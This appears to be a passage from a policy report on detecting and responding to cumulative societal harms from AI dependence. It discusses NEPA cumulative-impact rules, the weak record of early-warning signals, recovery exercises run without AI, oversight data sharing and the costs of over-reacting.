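The requirement to analyze cumulative impacts was also easy to remove. A 2020 rule repealed the definition of cumulative impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. The Trump administration withdrew all of the Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations in 2025, and the Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, stopped requiring cumulative impact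 analysis, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

NEPA itself remains in force. The law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Trump Administration Rescinds CEQ's NEPA Regulations and Issues Guidance to Agencies* explains that agencies should still study "reasonably foreseeable effects", whether or not those effects could be called cumulative. But the Department of the Interior (2026) describes a renewed focus on the effects of an agency's own proposal, which makes it less likely that anyone will add up the effects of decisions by 400 agencies.

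### Early-warning signals

Ecologists have tried to detect an approaching collapse from a system's ordinary fluctuations. As in the grazing model, recovery from small shocks slows near a threshold, which changes those fluctuations measurably. Suppose a system recovers from half of any small disturbance within a week. The correlation between its condition in one week and the next is then 0.5. If it recovers from only a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9, and the same disturbances produce about four times as much variance. Researchers therefore look for rising correlation or variance.

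These signals have a poor record in the field. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) summarises a test by Burthe and colleagues on long-term records of 55 groups of marine and freshwater organisms:

| Signal | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising correlation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

Only about one in seven alarms based on variance was correct, and variance gave warning of about a fifth of the changes that occurred. The same paper cites a review of more than 200 studies that found mixed results. More recently, *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) reports that common indicators are bad at predicting when forests will die off, and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this signal did not give usable warning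 of honey bee colony collapse.

Some false alarms occur because the warning signals can have other causes. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) showed that a stable system with no threshold nearby can produce the full set of signals if its parts affect one another unequally. The paper reports this pattern both in its equations and in brain activity during epileptic seizures.

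Other apparent false alarms precede a different change from the one being watched for. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for signals in students' results in mathematics practice. Nearly 78% of students who showed signals early later had a major change in their grades. But the signals don't show whether grades will improve or decline, so a regulator who saw them in a school system wouldn't know whether to worry.

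To test whether the signals work for societies, researchers would need frequent measurements from many societies that changed abruptly and from others that didn't. They have no examples of societies that collapsed because of AI. The signals may still help researchers decide where to look more closely, but they are too unreliable to justify restrictions by themselves.

### Switching off the AI to test recovery

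Organisations can test their capacity for recovery by causing a small, controlled failure, rather than inferring it from statistical data. In a recovery exercise, staff work without the AI for a day or longer while observers record how much they get done, how many mistakes they make and how long the service takes to return to normal.

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day. When it introduces the system, it has 20 officials who can each decide 40 claims a day without AI. If the system failed for ten working days, they would decide 800 claims a day and leave a backlog of 2,000. Five years later, only ten of these officials remain, and the same failure would leave a backlog of 6,000. The office has decided 1,000 claims a day throughout and had no incidents to report, so only an exercise with the system switched off would reveal the change.

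The simulator study of airline pilots worked in much the same way. Banking regulators' stress tests serve a similar purpose in finance, though they usually estimate the effects of a shock without causing one.

An audit could also test whether an organisation could permanently take back a job it has delegated to AI. The welfare office would need legal authority to decide claims without the AI, records that people can read, a contract that lets it leave its supplier, and enough experienced officials to train others. Auditors could check these conditions on paper, then have officials decide 5% of claims without the AI for three months.

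Both methods can give false reassurance. Staff who know the date of an exercise can prepare for it, and those who always rehearse the same failure may not cope with a different one. Separate exercises also miss shared weaknesses, since each of the ten welfare offices could pass by borrowing staff from the others. To test for this, several offices would have to switch off their systems on the same day, which would be more realistic but also more disruptive for claimants.

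Measuring the resilience of a whole society is much harder. In their 2026 framework, Gomez and colleagues assess whether damage is reversible by checking, in four steps, whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state. This helps officials judge an incident, but it doesn't measure how well a country would cope with the next one. They also mention a 2025 proposal by Gandhi and colleagues for assessing a society's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. Results from many recovery exercises would give such an assessment concrete data.

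### Who would hold the data, and who could act?

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Sharing data could reveal links between sectors. For example, a health regulator might learn that hospitals planned to rely on an emergency service that was losing staff. A separate central authority would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, to guard against decisive risk.

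Given how badly statistical signals have performed in ecology, these bodies would probably learn more from recovery times and exercise results. The data would have to come from several places:

| Measurement | Who would hold the data | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failures with a shared cause | Organisations that use the AI, and its developer | Sector regulators |
| Rates of harm among users | Mostly AI developers | AI regulators, if developers have to report |
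| Complaints from different groups | Complaint bodies, with user numbers from the provider | Regulators and courts |
| Combined effects of planned uses | Organisations planning to adopt AI | Governments that approve or pay for the projects |
| Performance without the AI | Organisations that run exercises | Their managers, regulators and insurers |

Developers see most of the danger signs but have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Pooling developers' data still wouldn't reveal everything. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified the Russian disinformation campaigns in Gomez and colleagues' test, and Gomez and colleagues think even complete data from every developer would have missed the pattern.

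Somebody also has to act on the results. The Australian government received legal advice against the Robodebt method in 2014 but used the method anyway. One safeguard is to decide beforehand what a bad result will require. For instance, if an exercise showed that a ten-day AI failure would leave the welfare office with more than 4,000 undecided claims, the office might have to train more officials before automating anything else. This would let it keep using the AI without becoming more dependent on it.

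### The price of over-reaction

A society that monitored everything would get many false alarms. If regulators checked 500 indicators every month and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would get about 60 false alarms a year. Even if two real declines also set off alarms that year, only 2 of the 62 alarms would be correct. Officials might soon ignore all the alarms or restrict useful systems unnecessarily.

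Restrictions can do serious harm. If the results of the colonoscopy trials described earlier hold in ordinary practice, banning the AI for 100,000 patients would leave adenomas undetected in about 8,000 more of them. Li and colleagues also warn against treating every change in users as harm. They mention studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions, and want safeguards that preserve such benefits.

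Reviews can become a burden too. The Council on Environmental Quality's 2026 rule cites a 2025 Supreme Court decision in which the court complained that NEPA had grown from a modest procedural requirement into an obstacle that could "paralyze" agencies. The court said agencies that feared lawsuits were spending increasing amounts of time on increasingly long reviews. If every office had to study the combined effect of all AI use before buying a transcription program, similar delays would probably follow, and the backlash might remove useful reviews along with pointless ones.

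Regulators can limit this harm by starting with the least disruptive response. An unusual rise in complaints could lead to a closer look at the data, and a worrying statistical signal could lead to a recovery exercise. If staff do well, the organisation has lost only a day or two of normal work. If they do badly, the regulator could require more training or a slower expansion of the AI. It could reserve bans for harms that are severe or becoming hard to reverse.
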